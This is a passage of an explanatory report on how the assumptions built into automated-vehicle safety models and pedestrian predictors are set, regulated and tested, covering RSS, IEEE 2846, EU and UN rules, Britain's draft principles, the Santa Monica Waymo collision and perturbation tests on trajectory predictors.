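$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a_{\max}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

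Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max}$ until it reacts, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the model allows for.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with $\rho=0.3$ s, $a_{\max}=2$ m/s² and $b_{\min}=6$ m/s². If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the safe gap is 9.7 m. Raising the assumed maximum to 10 m/s² increases the gap to 12.1 m.

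RSS also has rules for sideways gaps, right of way and places with poor visibility. A car that follows them should never cause a collision, as RSS defines cause, though other road users may still run into it. The assumed limits therefore affect who is blamed as well as how much distance the car keeps. If the assumed maximum speed for someone running into the road is 2 m/s, a car that hits a child running at 3 m/s may have followed every rule and so not be to blame under RSS.

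Set-based prediction, which Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich helped to develop, calculates the region a person could occupy at each future moment. For a pedestrian at position $p_0$ with velocity $v_0$, a simple version is

$$\mathcal R(t)=\big\{p:\ \lVert p-p_0-v_0t\rVert\le\tfrac12a_{\max}t^2\ \text{ and }\ \lVert p-p_0\rVert\le v_{\max}t\big\}$$

The first condition limits acceleration and the second limits speed. With a top speed of 2 m/s and a high limit on acceleration, someone standing still could reach anywhere within 6 m in three seconds. On an ordinary street, that region could cover the pavement and more than one lane.

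The car can still drive past, because the planner only has to check at each step that the car can stop or steer clear in time. Developers can also shrink the region by assuming that people follow traffic rules. For example, the system can assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing will stay off the road, and drop that assumption once the pedestrian steps onto it. Until then, the system repeats a version of Uber's omission of jaywalkers.

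Displacement error is of little use for judging a predictor that outputs a region rather than a single path. A tester can instead count how often real people leave the region and measure how much of the road it blocks. If the predictor assumes wider limits on how people move, they leave the region less often, but it blocks more of the road. An authority could set a maximum for how often people may leave the region, but it would have to check children separately, because a large share of running children could exceed a limit that 99 per cent of pedestrians stay within.

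### A standard without values

IEEE, an engineers' professional body, issued standard 2846 in 2022 to specify what such safety models must assume. According to the working group's slides, *Overview of P2846* (2022), the binding part of the standard contains a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour in common driving scenarios. These assumptions cover pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users, and vehicles with or without a human driver.

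Developers express each assumption as a bound on a kinematic property, a quantity that describes movement, such as speed or acceleration. For example, a safety model needs a top speed for a pedestrian who might cross and a limit on how hard a cyclist riding ahead might brake.

The standard does not set values for these bounds. IEEE (2024) published a separate recommended practice, 3321, on how to find suitable values for a scenario, update them as the scenario develops, and check them against the safety model's output. IEEE notes that complying with this practice does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Developers who need data can consult *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022), which covers standards, regulations and scientific publications on how road users move. IEEE approved an amendment in 2025 that still describes a minimum set of assumptions.

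Leaving the values open makes sense because people move differently outside a primary school than beside a motorway. But one developer could assume that pedestrians cross at up to 1.4 m/s and another at up to 3 m/s, and both could say that they had bounded the pedestrian's speed. The standard is useful mainly because it makes developers state the assumption, so that a regulator or an accident investigator can question it.

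### Crossing speeds in European law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* does supply numbers. It sets the conditions under which national authorities may approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

Its annexes contain several of the ethical aims found in the expert group's report. Systems must give the highest priority to protecting human life, take the vulnerability of road users into account when avoiding a collision, and not put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. If a risk to life is unavoidable, they may not weigh people by personal characteristics. For people crossing the road, the Commission turned the general aim of protection into the following outcomes:

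| Person crossing | Crossing speed | Car's speed | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view | Up to 5 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | No collision |
| Cyclist in view | Up to 15 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | No collision |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hidden from view | None stated | None stated | Impact speed cut by at least 20 km/h |
| Any road user, during automated valet parking (since March 2026) | None stated | Up to 30 km/h | No collision |

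The first three rows apply to urban and rural roads. For pedestrians on motorways, the Commission refers to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses faster than the stated speed and the car can no longer avoid a collision, the system may switch to reducing the force of the impact, provided the manufacturer shows that this makes people safer. Ordinary road users can exceed these speeds. An adult's brisk walk can be faster than 5 km/h, and the motor of an ordinary European electric bicycle assists its rider up to 25 km/h.

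The Commission treated these speeds as only part of what is foreseeable. Manufacturers must also create scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and they should not limit the values they choose to those already in databases. A developer therefore cannot rule out running children just because its recordings contain none. The annex also lists pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk among ordinary events, and wheelchair users among the people a system might have to detect.

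Manufacturers may also depart from the numbers if they document their own assumptions, support them with data from vehicles in service, and show that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Allowing departures lets manufacturers use better data, but the national approval authority then has to judge whether a weaker bound is acceptable.

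Another provision covers vehicles and cyclists that cut in and pedestrians who might start to cross. It requires the car to avoid a collision when the time to collision at that moment is above a limit. The published limits match the formula

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{\min}=\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the relative speed, $\beta$ is the car's maximum braking, $\rho$ is its reaction time and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with belted occupants, the Commission assumed $\beta=6$ m/s², $\rho=0.1$ s and $\tau=0.3$ s. At 60 km/h the limit is 1.64 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 2.3 m.

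Someone standing closer than that to the car's path could step out too late for the car to brake in time. To protect that person, the car must predict the step or slow down beforehand. The Commission requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists, whether in view or hidden, but gives no figure for how early or how reliably a system must anticipate them. The law's numerical requirements apply to the vehicle's performance, and it sets no separate threshold for the predictor.

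The track tests use the same speeds. They include a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, sometimes with a ball or shopping bag nearby, and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. In another test, the car turns right across the path of a cyclist travelling in the same direction. The tests also check that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

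*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, left the crossing speeds unchanged but added stricter rules for automated valet parking. A car that is parking itself must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The rule does not cap the assumed walking speed, so the manufacturer has to choose a driving speed, up to 30 km/h, at which the car can comply.

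Lawmakers accept a very cautious rule for parking, where driving slowly has few drawbacks. But the amendment requires the manufacturer to set another limit, the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The collision tests use this object, so if a manufacturer specifies an older child, the tests do not show that its system can detect a toddler. The approval authority, which sets the pass criteria and may add tests, would need to check this choice closely.

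### A pedestrian behind a van

A simple example shows how the speed assumed for pedestrians limits the speed of traffic. A pedestrian appears from behind a parked van, 1.5 m from the path of an automated car. The car reacts in 0.3 s and then brakes at 7 m/s². A pedestrian moving at $w$ m/s reaches the car's path after $T=1.5/w$ seconds.

The worst moment for the pedestrian to appear is when the car, at its current speed $v$, would reach the crossing point at exactly the same time. If the car were closer, its front would pass before the pedestrian arrived. If it were further away, it would have more room to brake. At the worst moment the car is $vT$ away, and it stops in time only if

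$$vT\ge v\rho+\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v\le 2a(T-\rho)$$

At 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s, the pedestrian takes 1.08 s to reach the car's path. The highest safe speed is therefore $2\times7\times(1.08-0.3)=10.9$ m/s, or about 39 km/h. Faster pedestrians reduce it sharply:

| Assumed speed of the pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
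| 5 km/h (1.39 m/s) | 1.08 s | 39 km/h |
| 2 m/s | 0.75 s | 23 km/h |
| 3 m/s | 0.50 s | 10 km/h |
| 4 m/s | 0.38 s | 4 km/h |
| 5 m/s | 0.30 s | 0 km/h |

Better brakes would not change the pattern much. The European regulation's values for braking and reaction time give about 36 km/h for the walker and 11 km/h for someone running at 3 m/s. The calculation counts only collisions with the front of the car and does not account for the chance that the pedestrian sees the car and stops.

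If the car drives at 39 km/h because its designers assumed that pedestrians would walk, and a child runs out at 3 m/s at the worst moment, the car will brake too late to slow down much and will hit the child at about 34 km/h. Driving at 10 km/h instead would protect the child but lengthen the trip along a 500 m street lined with parked vans from 46 seconds to about three minutes.

The European rule for hidden pedestrians requires the car to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, but not to stop. A car that approaches the van at 60 km/h would meet this requirement for the walker, whom it would hit at about 35 km/h in the worst case. In the worst case for the runner, the car would have too little time to slow by 20 km/h, whatever its approach speed. The rule does not specify a crossing speed for hidden pedestrians, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer must plan for the runner.

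### How much caution is reasonable

Whether the car should pass the van at 39 or 10 km/h depends on how much delay people should accept to protect a child who may not be there, and no test of braking or prediction can settle that. Setting a maximum walking speed for the car to assume therefore means weighing protection against mobility, even when an engineer chooses it as a technical setting.

Tight bounds on how road users are assumed to behave leave out people who act as children often do. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). She was running across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. The collision makes it hard to call a child running out from behind a parked vehicle unforeseeable,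 though it does not on its own show that Waymo's assumptions were wrong.

Loose bounds create different dangers, such as the needless braking that contributed to Zoox's collisions with motorcyclists. The IEEE working group also wanted assumptions that let cars drive safely without "unnecessarily constraining" them. If a planner assumed that anyone behind a van might sprint out at 5 m/s, the car in the example could never pass the van.

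Other drivers may also take advantage of a cautious car. In a public comment quoted in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, Maxim Vovenko warned that drivers who recognise an automated vehicle might cut in front of it or force it to yield. This is one person's prediction, without data on how often it happens. It is a better argument against yielding to every aggressive driver than against slowing down for hidden children, because the children are not taking advantage of the car's caution.

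A stronger argument for tighter bounds is that the worst case requires unlucky timing. At 39 km/h, the car would miss the running child by continuing if it was less than 5.5 m away when the child appeared, or by braking if it was more than 11.8 m away. The car crosses the dangerous stretch between those distances in about 0.6 seconds. Most vans have nobody behind them, and on any one pass a child is very unlikely to run out in that time. A planner that uses probabilities can account for how unlikely this is, while a strict worst-case planner has to assume at every van that a child may run out at the worst moment.

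But a large fleet passes so many vans that even very unlikely timing will eventually happen, and the child has not agreed to the risk. Using probabilities also brings back the calibration problem, because a predictor has few examples from which to learn how often a hidden child runs out.

Bounds that vary with the place avoid much of the conflict. A car could assume that pedestrians may run out from beside parked vehicles near a school at the end of the day, but that they will walk on a wide road with a clear view. IEEE's recommended practice supports this approach, since it ties values to the scenario and revises them as the scenario develops. Such bounds would still not protect a child who runs out where the risk can't be predicted from the map or the time of day.

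The car can also pass 1 m further from the van, which widens the gap to 2.5 m and lets it stop for the runner from about 27 km/h instead of 10. Moving over has little downside when the next lane is empty, and it should be considered before anyone argues that protecting children would stop traffic. On a narrow street, someone must still choose between speed and protection, and a public authority is better placed to do so than a developer that profits from faster trips. IEEE acknowledges in a white paper on formal safety models that road transport will always involve some risk, so whoever sets the bound must also decide which risk to accept.

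### Emergency scenes and the letter of July 2026

Foreseeability also applies to whole situations. Developers call rare or extreme situations "edge cases", a label that can suggest a system may be ready for the road even if it doesn't handle them well. The US road safety regulator rejected that label for emergency scenes in a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026.

NHTSA (2026) wrote that, over several months, driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency". The term means that a system performs its intended function inadequately even though no part has broken.

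The scale of a fleet supports his view. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles. A private motorist might go most of a year without seeing one, but a fleet driving 15 million miles a month would meet 1,500 a month. Emergency scenes also matter more than their frequency suggests, because a blocked ambulance endangers someone who may be nowhere near the car.

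In 2022, the European regulation listed road accidents, emergency vehicles and law enforcement officers among the things a system might have to detect and respond to. NHTSA's letter came later, after driverless cars were in wide use. It changed which gaps developers could present as acceptable, although the law stayed the same.

TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) reported that companies had to present solutions by the end of July, but in the letter, NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by then to hear them. The letter specified no penalties, though NHTSA said it would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns. TNW also cited a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents up to March in which emergency workers had to take control of Waymo cars.

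Nine days after the letter, Campbell (2026) reported in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* that Zoox had issued a recall over heavy smoke. NHTSA had listed smoke among the hazards, but the timing does not show that the letter prompted the recall.

California went further with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), it provides for local penalties when driverless vehicles block emergency operations and requires technicians who can attend incidents in person. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The requirements mainly cover how companies respond when a car causes an obstruction, so they push developers to improve prediction without defining how good it must be.

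The letter doesn't set numerical targets either for how early a car must recognise a police cordon, what share of emergency scenes it must handle correctly, or how quickly it must clear the way for an ambulance. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the announcement that accompanied the letter, says the agency has begun to develop performance standards for automated vehicles that would meet the legal requirement of objectivity. Until it completes them, US developers will mostly choose their own thresholds for emergency scenes, as they do for the assumed speed of a child behind a van.

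## The careful and competent driver as a benchmark in UN and British rules

The US regulator's letter on emergency scenes set no numerical target for developers. The UN's vehicle forum set a general standard on 24 June 2026, when it adopted rules requiring an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A week earlier, the British government had begun consulting on principles with almost the same benchmark.

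British courts already judge careless driving against the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is stricter than that of the average driver. Before a prediction system can be tested against this standard, someone has to decide what such a driver would have foreseen, how soon they would have reacted, and how closely the car must match that performance.

### The UN rules

The forum adopted two closely related texts because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, the vehicles covered by Regulation 185 include cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers.

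Both texts impose duties towards other road users. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, quotes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The draft contained no quantitative performance requirements.

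How much the duty not to cause a collision protects people depends on what counts as causing one, as it does in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The comparison with a careful driver therefore has to determine how much the car should have predicted.

UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), from the UN commission that hosts the forum, records a proposal by the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further in July.

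Manufacturers must show that they meet the standard through a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. For a predictor, one claim might be that the car anticipates people stepping out from between parked vehicles. The manufacturer would explain why the test scenes represent real streets and present the test results as evidence. An authority can audit the case or ask for more tests, but the manufacturer proposes the measure and the pass mark.

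After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls "critical and significant occurrences". They must also update their list of hazards based on what they learn.

Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests. Relying on processes lets a manufacturer include hazards that no regulator has listed, but it makes results hard to compare. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, objected that the careful-driver standard "lacks objective measurement criteria" and asked for scenario-based metrics. The group also warned against writing the standard into law too early, so its proposal could have left developers without a binding benchmark for some time.

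Adoption by the forum alone does not make either text binding on manufacturers. The United Nations (2026) recorded in a treaty notice dated 30 July that the Secretary-General received Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026. Countries have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible for Regulation 185.

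The global regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process and can decline to adopt the text if it gives written reasons. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the regulation into federal law.

### Guidance on the careful driver

The forum is also preparing guidance on how to apply both texts. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version dated 13 November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption.

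Britain proposed wording on the careful driver in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they had interpreted the standard and could use either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. A fuller UNECE proposal, also titled *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them. Data about human drivers would need to be suitably selected and processed.

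Under that wording, two manufacturers could both claim to meet the standard even if they compared their cars with different imaginary drivers, one of whom reacts half a second sooner than the other. The approval authority would have to notice the difference and decide whether it mattered.

### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to these principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and must report on the fleet's performance every year. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft statement, and the department consulted on it from 17 June to 9 September 2026.

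Four of the ten principles bear most directly on prediction:

| Draft principle | Requirement | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Which hazards, how early and how reliably |
| 6 | Improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | The groups, the baseline and "disproportionate" |
| 7 | Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision | Speeds, distances and acceptable errors |
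| 10 | Compare the vehicle with unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding drivers in similar places | The drivers and the source of the data |

Principle 7 calls for vehicles to be "considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. An examiner could judge whether a vehicle was considerate in a particular scene, but the word does not give engineers a value to set.

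Principle 6 is weaker than the European expert group's rule that no group of road users may be made less safe. The European rule would forbid a 3 per cent rise in cyclists' risk even if everyone else's risk fell by half, but under Principle 6 a minister could call that rise proportionate. Elsewhere in the same document, the department wrote that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. The draft would match that aim if it dropped the word "disproportionate".

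The department left out a principle on driving without human monitoring because it considered this implicit in the statement. It assigned cyber security, explainability, passenger wellbeing, seat belts, software updates, cooperation with investigators and the sharing of lessons from incidents to other parts of the regulatory system. Most of these concern the company's conduct, so licence conditions are a reasonable place for them. Explainability is harder to separate from hazard prediction, because an examiner who sees a car slow down beside a parked van cannot tell whether it allowed for a hidden child or braked for a shadow.

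The Act would have allowed a standard above that of the careful and competent driver. The department chose a standard equivalent to that driver's because nobody had defined a higher one, and because going beyond the UN rules could delay the vehicles and their benefits. But it also cited research by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

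When the previous government proposed the careful-driver standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one.

The present government held its own call for evidence in 2025. It received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations, according to its summary, also published as the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Eleven of the organisations were safety or road user groups and seven were developers or manufacturers, but none was classified as a disability group. The department therefore had little organised input from disabled people when it drafted a principle meant to protect them.

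### Behaviours instead of crash statistics

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department rejected this because Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive after the minister has to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

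At US rates of pedestrian injury crashes, a fleet would need to drive roughly 8 million miles without one to show that it was safer than human drivers. Fifty pilot cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take more than three years to drive that far.

The department commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants also described careful driving in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, rather than crash rates. They gave moderate support to the careful-driver standard, though many found its wording ambiguous. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

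Officials are already turning this benchmark into assessments. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority compares the system with a driver skilled enough to start training as an examiner. That is a more demanding benchmark than an ordinary licence holder, although both could be called careful and competent.

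A driving test works for people partly because someone who gives way to one pedestrian will probably give way to another in a different coat. Software can fail on a change that seems trivial to a person, as Uber's did when it kept reclassifying a woman with a bicycle. An automated car therefore needs to be tested many more times than a learner driver, with small variations each time.

The department's reasons also apply only to targets for crashes. An examiner could stage 200 crossings on a track or in simulation and count the failures before any passenger rode in the car. If there were no failures, the true failure rate in such scenes would probably be below $3/200=1.5$ per cent, provided the scenes were independent and representative. A minister could set a maximum for the failure rate without waiting for anyone to be injured.

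### What a test of anticipation needs

To test Principle 3 using a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a vehicle near a school, an authority would have to specify details including where the vehicle stands, how fast the child runs and how close the automated car is when the child appears. It would also need a reaction time for the careful driver, a rule for when to start measuring it, and a pass mark, such as no collision in 99 per cent of test runs or an impact no harder than the careful driver's.

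If measurement starts when a child comes into view, the test covers only reaction. Starting it earlier, when the car enters a street with a school and double-parked vehicles, also tests anticipation, because a careful driver would already be slowing down.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised a similar problem in its comments on the draft EU rules for fully automated vehicles. It welcomed the requirement for anticipatory behaviour but complained that the rules did not explicitly provide for assessing it.

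Displacement error cannot measure how well a predictor handles a hidden child, because the child has no observed path to forecast from. A tester could record the probability the predictor assigns to someone emerging, or measure the car's speed as it passes. The speed matters more to the child's safety, but a low speed would not show that the predictor was good, because the car might drive slowly everywhere.

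Some new systems have no separate predictor to examine, because one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. In a presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that it is hard to see how these end-to-end models make decisions and to find the causes of a crash. A behavioural test would still work for these systems, which is a good argument for the British approach.

The European Commission has tested warning measures for cars already on the road, in a study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The study used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US research project that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The gap to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These results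 are promising for collisions between vehicles, but the gap to the vehicle ahead gives no warning of a child beside that vehicle.

### A computed driver

A reference driver model replaces the phrase "careful and competent" with a calculation. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping contains such a model for responding to vehicles that cut in on a motorway. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g 0.6 seconds later.

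Fixed reaction times suit a cut-in, where the danger begins when the other vehicle has moved sideways by a set distance. In a city, the moment danger begins is often unclear. A pedestrian may drift towards the kerb for two seconds or run out from behind a van, and a driver's reaction time differs between the two cases.

Waymo's NIEON model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (2024), Engström and colleagues at Waymo explained how the company derives the model's reaction time. They treated a reaction as the result of surprise at events that contradict the driver's expectations.

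Using recordings of crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, analysts identified the moment $t_1$ when the scene first contradicted a driver's reasonable expectation, and the moment $t_2$ when the contradiction had become clear. The researchers then fitted the response times of real drivers to the length of that interval. In simplified form:

$$\rho=\alpha+\beta\,(t_2-t_1)$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time, measured from $t_1$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the recordings. The response time is longer when a danger builds up slowly than when it appears suddenly.

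To replay a collision, an analyst puts the computed driver in the automated car's place, usually at the same speed and position. The driver continues at speed $v$ for the response time and then brakes. If the point of impact is a distance $D$ away at $t_1$, and the driver brakes at a constant rate $b$, the impact speed is

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{\max\big(0,\;v^2-2b\,(D-v\rho)\big)}$$

as long as braking begins before the impact. A fuller model would let the braking build up gradually and allow the driver to steer. The analyst can then convert the impact speed into a risk of injury.

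Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, applied the model in 2022 to reconstructed fatal collisions from Chandler, Arizona. The computed driver avoided 62.5 per cent of them and Waymo's system avoided 75 per cent. The real drivers had avoided none of these collisions, so an attentive person is a demanding benchmark. The results are weaker evidence of which of the two is better, because the set was small and the company simulated both drivers.

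### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no human driver hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica. Her injuries were minor. It was the morning drop-off, and other children, a crossing guard and more double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to NHTSA.

Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The claimed difference is important because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Waymo's statement did not give the response time, braking rate or distance used to calculate the 14 mph figure.

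NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe collision, opened its own inquiry.

The published speeds allow a rough check. If both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 7 m/s², Waymo's car braked for 3.6 m to slow to 6 mph, while the modelled human braked for only 1.3 m and slowed to 14 mph. The 2.3 m difference means the human reacted about 0.3 seconds later than the car. That delay is plausible, but the impact speed is sensitive to it. A human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than modelled would have hit the girl at about 12 mph.

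The approach speed matters even more. The next table uses response times of 0.7 seconds for the car and 1.0 second for the human, which are illustrative but reproduce Waymo's two figures. It assumes that the girl appears 8.9 m ahead each time:

| Approach speed | Impact speed, attentive human | Impact speed, Waymo's car |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 12 mph | Stops in time |
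| 15 mph | 8 mph | Stops in time |
| 14 mph | 3 mph | Stops in time |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driver approaching at 14 mph would have hit the girl more gently than Waymo's car did, despite reacting later. At 13 mph, the human would have stopped before reaching her. This holds for any human response time from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds, assuming the car always responds 0.3 seconds sooner. Waymo's car would also have avoided the collision at 16 mph, slightly below its actual speed.

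These figures support the objection that a careful driver would have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. Waymo's comparison covers only whether the car or a perfectly attentive human driver would have braked better from 17 mph, and its conclusion may well be right. But the comparison assumes that the human driver was going at the car's speed, so it cannot show whether that speed was careful.

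Waymo can fairly reply that many people drive past schools faster than 17 mph, and that real drivers, unlike the modelled one, look away. A slower car would also have reached the SUV later, when the girl might have been somewhere else. These points make it likely that an ordinary driver would have done worse, but they don't show what a careful driver, the benchmark in the UN and British texts, would have done.

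The model's assumptions also support the objection. If a driver's response depends on surprise, a driver who expects children to run out near a school should be less surprised when one does, and should react sooner. An analyst who leaves this expectation out of the model makes the human driver look slower than a careful person would be.

Britain's draft principles would give an authority grounds to examine the approach speed. Principle 1 requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code, which tells drivers to go slowly near schools and warns that children may run into the road unexpectedly. Principle 10 calls for comparisons with law-abiding drivers in similar circumstances. An authority could measure how fast such drivers pass schools at drop-off time and use that as the computed driver's initial speed.

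But a benchmark built from measured speeds would reproduce local habits, including bad ones. If most drivers legally pass a school at 20 mph, Waymo's 17 mph would have counted as cautious. The authority would then have to decide whether a careful driver is one who drives as most law-abiding people do or one who could have stopped for the child.

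## Tests that disturb the input or hold back rare scenes

The UN and British rules compare the whole vehicle with a careful driver, so a car with poor forecasts could pass because its planner is cautious. Researchers also test the predictor separately, on recorded traffic. They either change the recorded paths slightly and measure how much the forecasts shift, or train the model on common scenes and test it on rare ones. Developers can run both tests before anyone rides in the car. The scores are in metres, ratios and percentages, and relating them to injuries requires further argument.

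### Small changes to the observed paths

A perturbation test can search for a predicted collision as well as for the largest displacement error. Within a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, such as "no observed position moves more than 5 cm", the tester looks for the one that brings any two predicted paths closest together:

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta,\; i\ne j,\; t}\ \big\lVert \hat y_i^{\,t}(X+\delta)-\hat y_j^{\,t}(X+\delta)\big\rVert<d$$

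If the closest approach is smaller than $d$, roughly the width of a person, the model has predicted that two people will walk into each other. The tester can count this as an error without knowing what those people did next, because two people can't stand in the same spot.

Saadatnejad and colleagues used such a search in 2022 to produce the collision between forecasts described earlier, with a shift of less than 5 cm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not fully learned how people behave around each other. Ordinary sensor noise would rarely produce the exact shift the search found, so the finding shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

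A related test uses software to change the road layout in a recorded scene, rather than the people, and counts how often the predicted paths leave the road. Fernández Llorca and colleagues show three published models failing in this way. To check whether such roads exist, the testers searched images of real places for similar layouts, and found that a model also failed at sites in Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. The test covers only vehicles, since a pedestrian's path can leave the road and still be correct.

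### Attacks on models trained at German roundabouts

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) presented a platform that trains and tests different predictors under the same conditions. In one experiment, they disturbed the control inputs of vehicles in rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts, and limited how far the paths could move. They also limited changes to each vehicle's later path, so that comparing it with the forecast still made sense.

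The table shows the average displacement error for the best of six predicted paths when the attack targeted the model being tested:

| Model trained on rounD | Unaltered paths | Changes up to 25 cm | Changes up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |

Wayformer was the most accurate of the three models on ordinary data, so a developer who looked only at the first column would have chosen it, but its error rose more than sevenfold under attack. ADAPT was the least accurate on ordinary data but the most accurate under attack, by a wide margin.

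The results for Wayformer and AutoBot are odd for a worst-case test, though, because the errors barely differ between limits of 25 cm and 1 m, and the larger limit should allow much more damage. Changes designed to mislead ADAPT also raised AutoBot's error to about 14.5 m, as much as changes designed to mislead AutoBot itself. Schumann and colleagues concluded that an attacker might not need to know which model a car uses. But something common to all the altered data, such as the smoothing applied to the paths, may instead have raised these models' errors regardless of the attack. Testing the models on unattacked paths put through the same processing would help to distinguish between these explanations.

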